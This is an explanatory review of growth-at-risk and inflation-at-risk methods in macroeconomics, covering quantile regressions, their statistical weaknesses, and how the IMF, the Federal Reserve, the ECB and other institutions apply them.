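If the financial sector amplifies shocks, a central bank can reduce the risk of a slump by easing credit or making banks hold more capital. But if credit conditions are only a signal of that risk, easing them would lower the measured risk but not the actual risk.

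Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone favour amplification but acknowledge that the link could not be causal. They argue against one version of the signal explanation, in which markets react to changes in the risk of a rare disaster such as another Great Depression. Their measures of downside risk rise and fall too often for that to be likely.

Loria, Matthes and Zhang (2023), in *Assessing Macroeconomic Tail Risk*, tested whether one kind of shock was responsible. They first used the NFCI and current growth to estimate quantiles of growth in US industrial production over the next 12 months, with data from 1983 to 2019. They then measured how much those quantiles moved after four kinds of shock. The last column of the table shows the average response of the 10 per cent quantile in the first year, as a multiple of the median's response.

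| Shock | Measure | Response relative to the median |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy | Surprise moves in interest rate futures around Fed meetings | 5.9 |
| Credit | Changes in the premium on corporate bonds beyond default risk | 3.7 |
| Oil price | Rises above the highest price of the past three years | 3.8 |
| Uncertainty | Moves in the gold price around events that raised uncertainty | 4.7 |

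A shock that lowers the median by 0.25 percentage points would lower the 10 per cent quantile by between 0.9 and 1.5 points. The median moved more than the 90 per cent quantile, but the difference was not statistically significant. Loria and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry comes from a mechanism that all these shocks share rather than from the shocks themselves.

The four results are similar partly because of the method. The quantiles in the second step are weighted sums of the NFCI and current production growth, with weights from the first step, rather than new observations of growth. Suppose the weight on the NFCI is −2 for the 10 per cent quantile and −0.5 for the median. Any shock that raises the NFCI by half a point then lowers the 10 per cent quantile by 1 point and the median by 0.25, a ratio of four to one, whether it started in the oil market or at the Fed. The four ratios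 can differ because the shocks also affect production, and because the estimates for monetary policy use a shorter period.

The new finding is therefore that all four shocks tighten financial conditions. Loria and colleagues found almost the same responses when they rebuilt the quantiles using only the NFCI, but much weaker asymmetry when they used only industrial production.

Loria and colleagues also checked which kinds of economy would produce such results. In a simulated economy where shocks have five times their normal effect when credit is tight and activity is weak, the lower quantile again fell by more than the median, but in a linear economy it did not. A published model in which depositors can start a run on weak banks also reproduced the pattern, as did an economy in which the asymmetry began in general economic conditions and only passed through to financial conditions. They acknowledge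 that some of these cases are very hard to tell apart.

On balance, this favours amplification. If tight credit were only a signal, shocks as different as an oil price rise and an unexpected Fed decision would each need to have a long lower tail, whereas a weak banking system could explain all of those tails. The regression can't prove amplification, because its results would look the same whether tight credit deepens a slump or only signals that one is coming.

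### Few bad years

The method's largest weakness is that it relies on few bad outcomes. The data from 1973 to 2015 contain 168 quarters that are followed by four complete quarters, so only about eight outcomes fall below the 5 per cent line. Neighbouring four-quarter periods share three quarters, so those eight outcomes may come from two or three recessions. Different data for one recession could therefore change the slope considerably.

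Lafarguette and Wang suggest at least 60 quarters of data and preferably about 100, including some crises. Sixty quarters is a low minimum, because only three outcomes would lie below the 5 per cent line, which has three coefficients to estimate. Even a long sample provides almost no evidence about how a crisis would affect a country's growth if the country had no crisis in that time.

The shortage also limits how many predictors an economist can add. *Reading the Room with AI* uses 123 and warns that ordinary quantile regression on so many would fit past data well but forecast poorly. It therefore uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero by adding a penalty for large ones. Lafarguette and Wang recommend first combining the indicators into no more than five or six groups.

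A longer history contains more recessions, but the economy may have changed over that time. In the standard regression, a given tightening of credit has the same effect in 1975 as in 2015. *Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models* (2026) instead allows the slopes to change gradually, using monthly data on industrial production and corporate bond yields since 1919.

### Lines that cross

Each quantile has its own regression, so the results can contradict one another. Suppose the 5 per cent line is −2 × NFCI and the 25 per cent line is 1 − 0.8 × NFCI. When the NFCI is 1, the two quantiles are −2.0 and 0.2, which are consistent. When it is −1, they are 2.0 and 1.8. Growth would then have a 5 per cent chance of falling below 2.0 but a 25 per cent chance of falling below 1.8, which is impossible.

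Any two straight quantile lines with different slopes cross somewhere, but this matters in practice only if they cross at values that the predictors actually take. In growth-at-risk regressions, the lower quantile's line is usually steeper, so the risk of crossing is greatest when credit is unusually easy. The estimates then make the lower tail look safer than it can be.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, proposed a fix called rearrangement. The economist calculates quantiles at many levels for the current values of the predictors, then sorts those quantiles from lowest to highest. In the example, 1.8 becomes the 5 per cent quantile and 2.0 the 25 per cent quantile. Sorting removes the contradiction but adds no information about the tail.

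Another repair is to estimate all the quantiles together and not allow them to cross, as *Nonparametric Quantile Regression* (2022) does for curves that need not be straight. *Solution to the Non-Monotonicity and Crossing Problems in Quantile Regression* (2021) reports that smoothing also reduces crossing significantly. Fitting a skewed t-distribution has a similar effect, because the quantiles of any density are in the right order. But when the estimates cross, the fitted curve can't pass through all four of them, and a reader who sees only the curve won't know that they crossed.

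### The shape of the far tail

The fitted curve adds its own assumptions. It has a single peak, so it could not reproduce forecast B from the first section, where ordinary and bad years form two separate humps. The expected shortfall also depends on the part of the curve below the 5 per cent quantile, where no quantiles are estimated. Two curves that match all four estimated quantiles can therefore give different expected shortfalls.

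Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, found a deeper problem in the method that Adrian had helped to develop. The method fits a new ν every quarter, but ν has to be constant if the extreme quantiles are linear functions of the predictors. Far out in the tail of a skewed t-distribution, making an outcome ten times rarer multiplies its distance from the centre by about 10^(1/ν), which is 1.8 if ν is 4 and 1.3 if ν is 10. Linear quantiles require that multiple to be the same whatever the values of the predictors, so ν cannot change with them. With a constant ν, the expected shortfall far out in the tail is also roughly a fixed multiple of the quantile, so it adds little information.

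Their fix is to estimate directly how the fatness of each tail depends on the predictors, using only outcomes in that tail. They compared the two methods on US data from 1893 to 2016, with a measure of financial stress taken from newspapers. Given credit conditions at the end of 2008, growth-at-risk for the next year was −10.2 per cent under the standard method and −4.6 per cent under theirs. These estimates differ from those in *Vulnerable Growth* because the longer data include the much more volatile economy before 1945.

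Both methods predicted each year using only earlier data. If their quantiles were accurate, growth would fall outside the range between the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles in about 10 per cent of quarters, or 49 of 488. It did so 27 times under the standard method and 48 times under the new one, so the standard method's ranges were too wide on average.

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang also consider −10.2 implausible because growth never fell below −7.2 per cent in their data. That argument is weaker, since the official national accounts show that American output fell by almost 13 per cent in 1932. For the year after the Wall Street crash of 1929, their method gave a range of −2.5 to 0.9 per cent, compared with −6.4 to 6.8 per cent under the standard method. Output fell by more than 8 per cent in 1930, which was below both ranges and further from the new one.

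## How do the IMF and central banks use growth-at-risk, and over what horizons?

Economists at the New York Fed developed growth-at-risk for practical use. According to Adrian and colleagues, these economists wanted to update their forecast distributions every six or seven weeks, in time for each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates. By the end of 2017, the IMF and the Federal Reserve Board had their own versions. The ECB, the OECD and the central banks of Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Norway and Japan have since applied the method.

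Growth-at-risk appeals to policymakers partly because it expresses financial risks in units of GDP growth. A committee can weigh a fall in the 5 per cent quantile of growth against a growth forecast of 2 per cent more easily than it can weigh a rise in bank leverage against that forecast. In *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018) argue that a shared unit would help financial stability officials coordinate with other policymakers and make those officials easier to hold to account.

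### The IMF's readings for the world economy

The IMF introduced the method in its October 2017 *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covered 21 economies and also estimated a distribution for global growth. According to Money and Banking, the median forecast at the end of 2016 was growth of 3.67 per cent in 2017, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 2.86 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of more than 5.58 per cent. The lower quantile was 0.8 percentage points below the median and the upper one was 1.9 points above it, so the distribution was skewed towards higher growth.

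Recent readings are much lower. The IMF's April 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report* estimated a 5 per cent chance that global growth would be below 0.4 per cent in the year ahead, down from an implied threshold of just under 1.4 per cent in October 2024. The IMF attributed the change to tighter financial conditions and greater economic uncertainty. The October 2025 edition described the risks as only modestly lower, and Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt* gives the new figure as 0.5 per cent.

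In *IMF Calls for Action to Guard against Three Major Financial Stability Risks*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Geng and Liu (2026) write that by October 2026 the IMF considered financial conditions relatively loose but thought risks to financial stability had risen. The IMF also raised its forecast of global growth in 2026 to 3.1 per cent. Loose conditions can coincide with rising risks if the risks lie beyond the usual one-year horizon.

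### Two versions at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Board's version appears in the Tealbook, the confidential briefing that Board staff prepare for each meeting of the rate-setting committee. Since 2017 the Tealbook has included an exhibit called Time-Varying Macroeconomic Risk. It shows a distribution for the errors in the staff's forecast, and the width and skew of that distribution depend on indicators of real activity, inflation, economic uncertainty and financial conditions. The Fed publishes each Tealbook about five years after the meeting.

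The exhibit originally covered risks only one year ahead. According to Adrian and colleagues, it could show balanced risks while the staff saw greater dangers further out, so the staff added a two-year version in April 2019. They suspended it during the pandemic because they judged its distributions unreliable. The staff's assessment can also differ from the one-year estimates. In July 2019, they judged that risks were tilted to the downside, although the estimates were not unusually wide or skewed.

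The New York Fed launched its public version, *Outlook-at-Risk*, on 17 May 2023 and updates it on the third Wednesday of every month. It gives distributions for GDP growth, unemployment and consumer price inflation, which the bank describes as research rather than an official estimate. The charts show the 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent quantiles, so the lowest published quantile is less extreme than the IMF's and the two are not directly comparable.

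The New York Fed's *Technical Background* (2023) explains the calculation, which starts with the average forecast in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey of private forecasters. Quantile regressions then estimate how the errors of past forecasts depended on the Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), the ECB's measure of strain in financial markets. If the average forecast is 2 per cent growth and the 10 per cent quantile of the errors at the current level of stress is −2.5 points, the 10 per cent quantile of growth is −0.5 per cent. If stress rises and the error quantile drops to −4 points, the growth quantile falls to −2 per cent, even if the average forecast is still 2 per cent. Adding the forecast and the error quantile is valid only if, at a given level of stress, the errors don't depend on the forecast.

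Figueres and Jarociński (2020) compared measures of financial conditions for the euro area and found the CISS more informative about the tails of growth than narrower indicators or a simple combination of them.

Liberty Street Economics (2023) reports that the 10 per cent quantile for average growth over the next four quarters was −0.1 per cent for November 2019, just before the pandemic, and −9.9 per cent for November 2008. The 2008 figure is somewhat doubtful because it is almost as low as the −10.2 per cent that Adrian, Sasaki and Wang considered implausible for the same period, and theirs was a 5 per cent quantile, which should be lower than a 10 per cent one. The New York Fed also calculated its figure long afterwards, using only data available in November 2008 but a stress index that ECB economists designed after the crisis.

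### A country-by-country reading for the euro area

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to euro area governments in financial trouble, has a growth-at-risk model. *Assessing macro-financial risks* (Iseringhausen, 2026) describes the model's two financial indicators. One averages share price, house price and credit growth with the short-term interest rate, all adjusted for inflation. The other measures market stress, mainly through volatility. The ESM estimates the model on 11 euro area countries, applies the results to all 21, and centres each country's distribution on the European Commission's forecast.

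With data up to the end of 2025, the model showed broadly balanced risks to euro area growth in 2026 and less downside risk than the historical average. Several countries still had a sizeable chance of contraction because their central forecasts were low. A poor growth-at-risk reading may therefore reflect a weak central forecast rather than trouble in the financial system.

The reading was out of date when the ESM published it in May 2026. War had broken out in the Middle East at the end of February, share prices had fallen and market stress had risen, but comparable house price figures only become available about three months after the quarter they cover. Private forecasters had cut their growth forecasts by then, although even the lowest forecast was above the worst 5 per cent of the pre-war distribution. The ESM uses the model in its internal risk assessments, alongside other tools and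 expert judgement.

### Risks beyond the first year

Most of these readings cover the year ahead, and easy credit makes growth look safer over that period. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024) warned that the easy conditions that contained near-term risks were also encouraging high asset prices, more public and private debt, and more borrowing by nonbank financial firms.

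Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues tested this idea on 11 advanced economies, with data for most of them from the 1970s to 2017. They used local projections, a method that the economist Òscar Jordà proposed in 2005. The usual alternative is to estimate how the economy moves from one quarter to the next and then chain the steps together. If easy credit raises growth-at-risk by 1 point next quarter and the effect fades by a fifth every quarter, a simple chain gives 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, and never turns negative. With local projections, the economist runs a separate regression for each horizon:

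Quantile τ of average growth over the next h quarters = αₕ + βₕ × FCI + other predictors

Here h runs from 1 to 12, and each country has its own constant. The effect of financial conditions, βₕ, can change sign as the horizon lengthens. But the twelve estimates aren't constrained to vary smoothly, so they can jump from one horizon to the next by chance.

The financial conditions index (FCI) combines up to 17 market measures, including credit spreads and share price volatility. It rises when conditions tighten, and one point is about one standard deviation. The other predictors are current growth, inflation, the growth of credit relative to GDP over the past two years, and a marker for credit booms. The marker applies when a country's financial conditions are among its loosest 30 per cent and its credit growth is among its fastest 30 per cent, which happened in about 8 per cent of cases.

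The table shows the estimated effects on the 5 per cent quantile. Because the regressions predict average annual growth since the starting date, multiplying each effect by the number of years gives the effect on the level of output.

| Quarters ahead | One-point easing: growth (points) | One-point easing: output (%) | Credit boom: growth (points) | Credit boom: output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
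| 4 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −4.1 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| 12 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

With easier conditions, the 5 per cent quantile of output is 0.7 per cent higher after one year and 0.7 per cent lower after three, so the later harm is about equal to the early benefit. The harm looks much smaller than the benefit when both are measured by average growth.

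A credit boom adds far more to the later risk, lowering the 5 per cent quantile of output by a further 4 per cent after two years. The timing is less certain than the table suggests, because the effect on growth jumps from almost nothing at four quarters to −2.3 points at six, and an effect that large probably doesn't appear so suddenly.

Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues also calculated growth-at-risk from different initial financial conditions. When conditions were in the loosest tenth and credit was booming, growth-at-risk was about −0.5 per cent in the near term and below −2 per cent at two years. From average conditions, it settled at about −0.5 per cent. From the tightest tenth, it began below −6 per cent, then recovered to about the same level as from average conditions.

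Loose financial conditions in a credit boom raised median growth by about half a percentage point at first, but that gain had disappeared after a year and did not make up for the extra risk.

The likely reason is that calm markets encourage risk-taking. When volatility is low, banks' risk models and capital rules allow them to lend more, and investors accept less compensation for risk. Borrowers and lenders then have more debt when a shock arrives, so more of them have to sell assets or cut spending at the same time. Economists call this the volatility paradox, because low measured risk helps create the conditions for a crisis.

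The trade-off doesn't depend entirely on the global financial crisis. When Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues left out 2005 to 2009, the later fall in growth-at-risk was smaller, but part of it remained statistically significant. However, leaving out those years also removes many of the bad outcomes needed to estimate growth-at-risk.

### Does easy credit cause the later risk?

As in the American data, financial conditions might signal trouble without causing it. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain why the later risk is greater when credit has grown quickly. Their argument is somewhat persuasive, but fast credit growth could itself be a sign of something else, such as excessive optimism about future incomes.

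They also ran a more direct test using granular instrumental variables. In a country with a few very large banks, trouble at one of them can raise the average default risk of the banking sector even if nothing has changed in the wider economy. Such episodes show how growth responds when financial conditions change for reasons unrelated to growth.

The test started with estimates of each bank's default risk from the rating agency Moody's. It removed the movements that banks in the same country had in common, weighted what remained by each bank's market value, and added it up to get a national measure of bank-specific shocks. It then used this measure to isolate the part of the country's average bank default risk that came from those shocks, and put that part into the quantile regressions in place of the FCI.

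Lower default risk again reduced the danger to growth in the near term and increased it later, and the later effect was larger than in the equivalent regressions without the correction. This is the best evidence that the relationship is causal, but it comes from only nine countries between 1999 and 2015, a period dominated by one global crisis. The sample excludes banks that disappeared during the period, probably including some that the crisis hit hardest. A shock to one large bank may also be related to the state of the economy, for example if the bank is in trouble because it lent too much to a housing market that is about to collapse.

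### Financial stress and financial vulnerability

An index of financial conditions can combine measures of stress, such as credit spreads and volatility, with measures of vulnerabilities, such as high debt and expensive housing. Stress can rise within days, while vulnerabilities build up over years and may do no visible harm until a shock hits.

*Medium-term growth-at-risk in the euro area*, a study for the ECB by Lang, Rusnák and Greiwe, found that both kinds of indicator helped to predict downside risk to growth one year ahead, but only the vulnerability indicators did so at three years and beyond. This fits an earlier paper by Detken, Fahr and Lang, *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term* (2018), which studied an indicator that combines credit, asset prices (including property), external imbalances and spillovers from abroad. On average, the indicator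 rose several years before financial crises, and higher levels were associated with more severe crises.

The ECB result suggests that loose conditions in the 11-country study may predict trouble two or three years later mainly because debts and asset prices tend to be high at such times. The study's regressions partly support this. Adding credit growth and the boom marker reduced the estimated effect of an easing on the 5 per cent quantile from −0.25 points to zero at eight quarters and from −0.32 to −0.23 at ten, but made no difference at twelve. Even with credit growth included, the index may still reflect other vulnerabilities, such as overpriced houses.

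Ma, Stebunovs and Temesvary (2026) extended the distinction to risks from abroad in *Transmission Growth-at-Risk*, a Federal Reserve Board paper. They added financial conditions and vulnerabilities in 21 foreign economies to a growth-at-risk model for the United States, using data from 1995 to 2023. Foreign vulnerabilities lowered US growth-at-risk at every horizon, and by more at eight quarters than at four. During the European debt crisis of 2010–12, they lowered it by up to 2 percentage points, even though US financial conditions were stabilising.

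Unlike the effect of financial conditions in the 11-country study, the effect of vulnerabilities never changed sign. Ma and colleagues conclude that vulnerabilities mostly amplify shocks. Tighter credit abroad had little effect on American growth-at-risk when foreign vulnerabilities were low, but a much larger effect when they were high. The effect came through trade and dollar finance in similar amounts, and high asset prices abroad mattered more than any other foreign vulnerability.

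Adding the foreign vulnerabilities improved the model's out-of-sample score by 53 per cent at eight quarters but barely changed the accuracy of its four-quarter forecasts. The improvement should be treated with caution because the data cover about 116 quarters, so only about six outcomes lie below the 5 per cent quantile, and because the foreign measures added little during either the Asian crisis or the global financial crisis.

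### What is a safer future worth?

Regulators who set rules on bank capital and borrowing find the vulnerability results more useful, because their tools work slowly. One such tool, the countercyclical capital buffer, requires banks to build up extra capital in good times so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in bad ones. Lang and Forletta (2019), in *Bank capital-at-risk*, found that rapid rises in credit and asset prices were followed by a greater risk of large bank losses three to five years later. A regulator who waits for market stress will therefore ask banks for more capital when they are least able to raise it.

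Growth-at-risk also helps regulators decide how severe a recession to assume when they test whether banks could survive one. Dallari and Gattini (2026) use it in *How severe are European regulatory stress test scenarios?* to judge the scenarios that the European Banking Authority has published over the past decade, which critics have called both too mild and implausibly harsh.

Tighter rules on capital or mortgage lending usually reduce growth now but raise its lower quantile later. The 11-country estimates allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Loose conditions in a credit boom add about 0.5 per cent to output in the first year, compared with average conditions. After two years they lower growth-at-risk by about 1.5 points a year, or 3 per cent of output in total. If that loss affects only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, its expected value is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 per cent of output, less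 than a third of the gain. A policymaker who cared only about expected output over those two years would therefore let the boom continue.

Preventing the boom is worthwhile if the later loss counts at least 3.3 times as heavily as the early gain. The loss may count that heavily, because slumps after financial crises last a long time. If output stayed 3 per cent lower for four years, the expected loss would be 0.6 per cent of a year's output, slightly more than the gain. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues cite research in which output took five to eight years to return to its earlier peak after recessions with financial stress. They add that losses matter more when interest rates are near zero or public debt is too high, because the government then has little room to respond.

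The damage may also extend beyond the worst 5 per cent. In the same study, the medium-term chance of negative growth was almost 20 per cent when loose conditions came with a credit boom and about 9 per cent when they did not. If the 3 per cent loss applied to the worst 10 per cent of outcomes, it would need to count only 1.7 times as heavily as the gain. Discounting makes little difference, because a rate of 3 per cent a year reduces the value of a loss two years away by about 6 per cent.

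This calculation assumes that a regulator can turn a boom into average conditions without doing other harm. The regressions don't show this, because they compare periods when credit happened to be loose with periods when it was not. A higher capital requirement might reduce lending, make banks safer or push borrowers towards non-bank lenders, and each would affect the lower tail differently. Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues accept that comparing policies would require a structural model, which describes how banks and borrowers respond to new rules.

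The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025), which monitors the EU's financial system, includes measures of resilience in its growth-at-risk model. Its estimates could still understate the benefits of capital, because regulators tend to demand more capital when they already see danger coming.

Timing is a further difficulty. In the 11-country estimates, a one-point tightening of financial conditions lowers growth-at-risk by 0.7 points over the following year and improves it only after more than two years. Tightening credit may therefore make a slump milder if it comes three years later but worse if it comes six months later, and a regulator cannot tell from the estimates at the time which case applies.

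## Can the same methods show risks to inflation?

Inflation-at-risk is a low or high quantile of the conditional distribution of future inflation. Economists estimate it with the same quantile regressions as growth-at-risk, but the result is harder to interpret. A fall in the 10 per cent quantile of inflation from 6 to 4 per cent is welcome, but an equal fall from 1.5 to −0.5 per cent is alarming.

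In the 2010s the ECB worried mostly about the lower tail, where inflation is very low or negative. Deflation, a general fall in prices, makes debts harder to repay, and a central bank whose interest rate is already near zero can do little about it. Mario Draghi, then the ECB's president, said in 2019 that by mid-2012 the sovereign debt crisis had "evolved from a tail risk for inflation into a material threat". After 2021 the danger was high inflation, in the upper tail. A model of inflation risk therefore has to estimate the risk of both kinds of rare event, but the sample used to fit it may contain only one.

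### The quantile Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency of wages and prices to rise faster when unemployment is low. Economists usually estimate it for average inflation. López-Salido and Loria (2021), in *Inflation at Risk*, estimated it separately for each quantile and added credit conditions:

Quantile τ of core inflation over the next year = μ + (1 − λ) × past inflation + λ × expected inflation + θ × unemployment gap + γ × relative import prices + δ × credit spread

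Past inflation is the average of the last four quarters, and expected inflation comes from long-term forecasts. The weights on the two add up to one. The unemployment gap is the unemployment rate minus its estimated natural rate, and relative import prices measure how much faster import prices are rising than other prices. The credit spread is the extra interest that companies pay because they might default. All the coefficients can differ between quantiles. Fitting a skewed t-distribution to four of the quantiles then gives a density, as in *Vulnerable Growth*.

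The table gives the estimates from a monthly version for the United States, which covers January 2000 to April 2019 and uses oil prices instead of import prices. The last two rows apply these estimates to two invented years, both with expected inflation of 2.5 per cent. The calm year has a credit spread of 2 points and no unemployment gap, and the crisis year has a spread of 7 points and a gap of 2.

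| | 10 per cent quantile | Median | 90 per cent quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (μ) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Weight on expected inflation (λ) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment gap (θ) | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Relative oil prices (γ) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Credit spread (δ) | −0.33 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Inflation in a calm year | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Inflation in a crisis year | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

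Between the calm year and the crisis, the median falls by 0.9 points and the 10 per cent quantile falls by 2.0 points, close to deflation. Most of the difference comes from the credit spread. López-Salido and Loria reject at the 1 per cent level the hypothesis that the spread has the same effect on the 10 per cent quantile as on the median.

Their explanation is that firms cut prices disproportionately when credit is tight and demand is falling. Firms that are short of cash keep their prices up to protect their revenue, but López-Salido and Loria think price cuts by other firms outweigh this.

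They found the same pattern in a model that switches between regimes of low, moderate and high inflation, where the effect of the credit spread was −0.33 in the low regime and −0.15 in the other two. Prices of inflation options also fit this pattern. When spreads were high, the options implied a higher probability of inflation below 1 per cent, and the link weakened at higher thresholds.

A third comparison is less convincing. López-Salido and Loria found that their densities were very similar to those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but they built the survey densities from the spread of respondents' point forecasts, which measures disagreement among respondents rather than uncertainty.

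The coefficients have also changed over time. Between 1973 and 1999, import prices had a strong effect on the upper tail of inflation, and past inflation still mattered. The coefficients from that period, applied to the Great Recession, would have implied a much greater risk of deflation than the newer ones did.

The newer estimates could mislead in the other direction. They put a weight of 1.00 on expected inflation, so past inflation has no effect on any quantile. If inflation jumped to 8 per cent and long-term expectations stayed at 2.5 per cent, the jump would not change the model's forecasts for the following year. That assumption fitted the two decades before the pandemic fairly well but was a poor guide to 2022.

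### The euro area is different

López-Salido and Loria estimated the same equation for the euro area with data from 1999 to 2017. A higher credit spread lowered all the quantiles by similar amounts, so it shifted the distribution without making it lopsided. Unemployment had its largest effect on the upper tail and little on the lower one, so a tight labour market raised the risk of high inflation more than a slack one raised the risk of low inflation.

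Past inflation still mattered for the euro area's lower tail, so a spell of low inflation made another more likely. This may explain why the 10 per cent quantile recovered in the United States but not in the euro area. In the United States it fell sharply in 2008 and was back near 2 per cent by the end of 2016. In the euro area it fell in 2008 and again in the sovereign debt crisis, and did not recover. By the end of 2011, the euro area's median was a little below 1 per cent and the estimated odds of deflation had risen sharply.

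The asymmetry in the US data depends partly on the price index. It is clear for core consumer prices, but the effects are more even for the core index of personal consumption expenditures, a broader measure. The sample starting in 2000 also contains only one severe financial crisis. A later version of the study, *Inflation at risk* (Lopez-Salido and Loria, 2024), uses a panel of OECD countries and includes the pandemic rise in inflation. It still finds that financial conditions have a nonlinear effect.

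### The ECB's search through 350 indicators

A Phillips curve starts from a theory about which predictors matter. In *Macro-at-Risk in the euro area*, an ECB occasional paper, Chahad, Mogliani and colleagues from European central banks instead started with about 350 quarterly series in nine groups. They discarded most of the foreign series, which left 135, and tested which of these improved density forecasts of growth, headline inflation and core inflation.

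The search had three steps. The first tested models with one to three predictors from a single group against a benchmark that used only the last two values of growth or inflation. The second combined up to five of the best predictors, with no more than one from each group. The third selected a handful of models to use alongside the ECB's projections.

They forecast one, four and eight quarters ahead and scored the forecasts against outcomes from 2013 to the third quarter of 2022. Where past versions of the data existed, each forecast used only the figures available at the time. The scores covered the whole density and the 10 and 90 per cent quantiles.

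In the first step, labour market indicators, especially unemployment and its estimated natural rate, were among the best predictors of the upper tail of inflation but added little for the lower tail. Money and credit indicators, such as bank loans to households, helped predict the lower tail, perhaps because weak lending accompanies weak demand. Measures of uncertainty helped predict both tails four and eight quarters ahead.

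Most of the advantage of labour market indicators came from the high inflation at the end of the sample. Just before the pandemic, they had done no better than other groups of indicators, and sometimes worse. The household saving ratio did well for an even shorter time. It was an excellent predictor of the upper tail in 2021 and 2022, when people had savings left over from the lockdowns, but lost its predictive power when Chahad and colleagues left out the years after the pandemic.

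Energy prices were poor predictors of the inflation surge, although they drove much of it. The models use past data, and energy prices did not signal the coming shock before Russia invaded Ukraine. Using energy futures prices would not have helped much, because they did not predict the rise in energy prices either.

For headline inflation, models with two predictors from different groups almost always beat models with up to three from a single group. The table shows how often each group appeared in the best combinations for forecasts four quarters ahead.

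| Group | Series | Inflation, lower tail | Inflation, upper tail | Growth, lower tail | Growth, upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions | 49 | 32% | 31% | 91% | 58% |
| Money and credit | 14 | 41% | 24% | 56% | 60% |
| Labour market | 5 | 24% | 37% | 24% | 0% |
| Prices and costs | 15 | 43% | 19% | 18% | 74% |
| Survey and market expectations | 11 | 38% | 56% | 18% | 30% |
| Uncertainty | 14 | 100% | 50% | 38% | 30% |
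| Other domestic | 31 | 11% | 85% | 32% | 44% |
| Commodity prices | 12 | 54% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Other external | 197 | 14% | 12% | 65% | 36% |

All the best combinations for the lower tail of inflation included a measure of uncertainty. Labour market indicators were less prominent than in the first step, probably because domestic prices and costs contain much of the same information. The saving ratio largely accounts for the 85 per cent for the "other domestic" group.

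The results for growth support the earlier literature. Financial conditions appeared in 91 per cent of the best combinations for forecasting the lower tail one year ahead. For forecasts two years ahead, their share was lower, at 58 per cent, while the share for labour market indicators was 66 per cent, up from 24 per cent.

These growth results come from an unusually easy test of the models' lower-tail forecasts, because the test period included almost no recessions. Scoring of the four-quarter forecasts began in 2014, after the sovereign debt recession, and left out the first three quarters of 2020.

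### What to do with 2020

Chahad and colleagues left out those quarters because the changes in GDP were so large. Euro area GDP fell by 11.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by 12.4 per cent in the third.

Quantile regression is sensitive to extreme predictors, even though a single extreme outcome has little effect on it, because moving a point that is already far below the line further down does not change the line. The regression uses current growth to predict future growth, so the collapse in one quarter becomes the predictor for the rebound in the next, and the estimates can then imply that a deep slump leads to a boom.

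They tested several remedies on a model that predicts growth from its last two values and the ECB's index of financial stress. The table shows the penalty for each quantile, where higher is worse, relative to the same model estimated only on data up to 2019.

| Treatment of the pandemic | 10 per cent quantile | Median | 90 per cent quantile | Average of five quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.19 |
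| Drop the first three quarters of 2020 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Add Covid deaths as a predictor | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Add Covid deaths and cases | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Add an index of people's movements | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.08 |

Dropping the three pandemic quarters was the simplest option and did best on average, but growth-at-risk then leaves out the risk of another pandemic. A policymaker who wants to include that risk has to add it by judgement. The pandemic had a much smaller effect on the inflation regressions.

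### From quarterly densities to calendar years

The models forecast growth and inflation from one quarter to the next, but the ECB's staff projections are for calendar years. Converting a point forecast is simple arithmetic, but converting a density is harder because the result depends on whether surprises in different quarters tend to go in the same direction.

Suppose prices are expected to rise by 0.5 per cent in each of four quarters, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points each time. Inflation over the year is roughly the sum, or 2 per cent. If the surprises are independent, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.4 × √4 = 0.8 points and the chance of deflation is 0.6 per cent. If every pair of surprises has a correlation of 0.5, the quarterly densities are the same, but the standard deviation of the sum is 1.26 points and the chance of deflation is almost 6 per cent.

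Chahad and colleagues estimate this dependence with a copula, a function that links separate distributions into a joint one. They first record the quantile at which each past outcome fell in its forecast density, so an outcome at the 90 per cent quantile gets a value of 0.9. They then measure how these values are correlated between horizons. Next, they draw sets of values with the same correlations, convert each value back into a quarterly rate using that quarter's density, and calculate the annual average. The averages from many draws form the calendar-year density.

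In simulations where the true annual density was known, the copula estimated it more accurately than a method that assumed independence. With skewed, fat-tailed shocks and 40 past forecasts, a standard measure of distance from the true density was 0.08 for the copula and 0.23 for the other method in the first year, and 0.12 and 0.27 in the third. The gain was smaller with 20 past forecasts.

### Centring the density on the staff forecast

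The calendar-year density still has its own centre, which may differ from the staff projection. Chahad and colleagues assume that the projection is the most likely outcome and move the density until its mode matches. They choose the skewed t-distribution that is closest to the original among those with the required mode and the original skewness. If P is the model's density and S the new one, they minimise

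Σ P(x) × log[P(x)/S(x)]

over draws x from the model.

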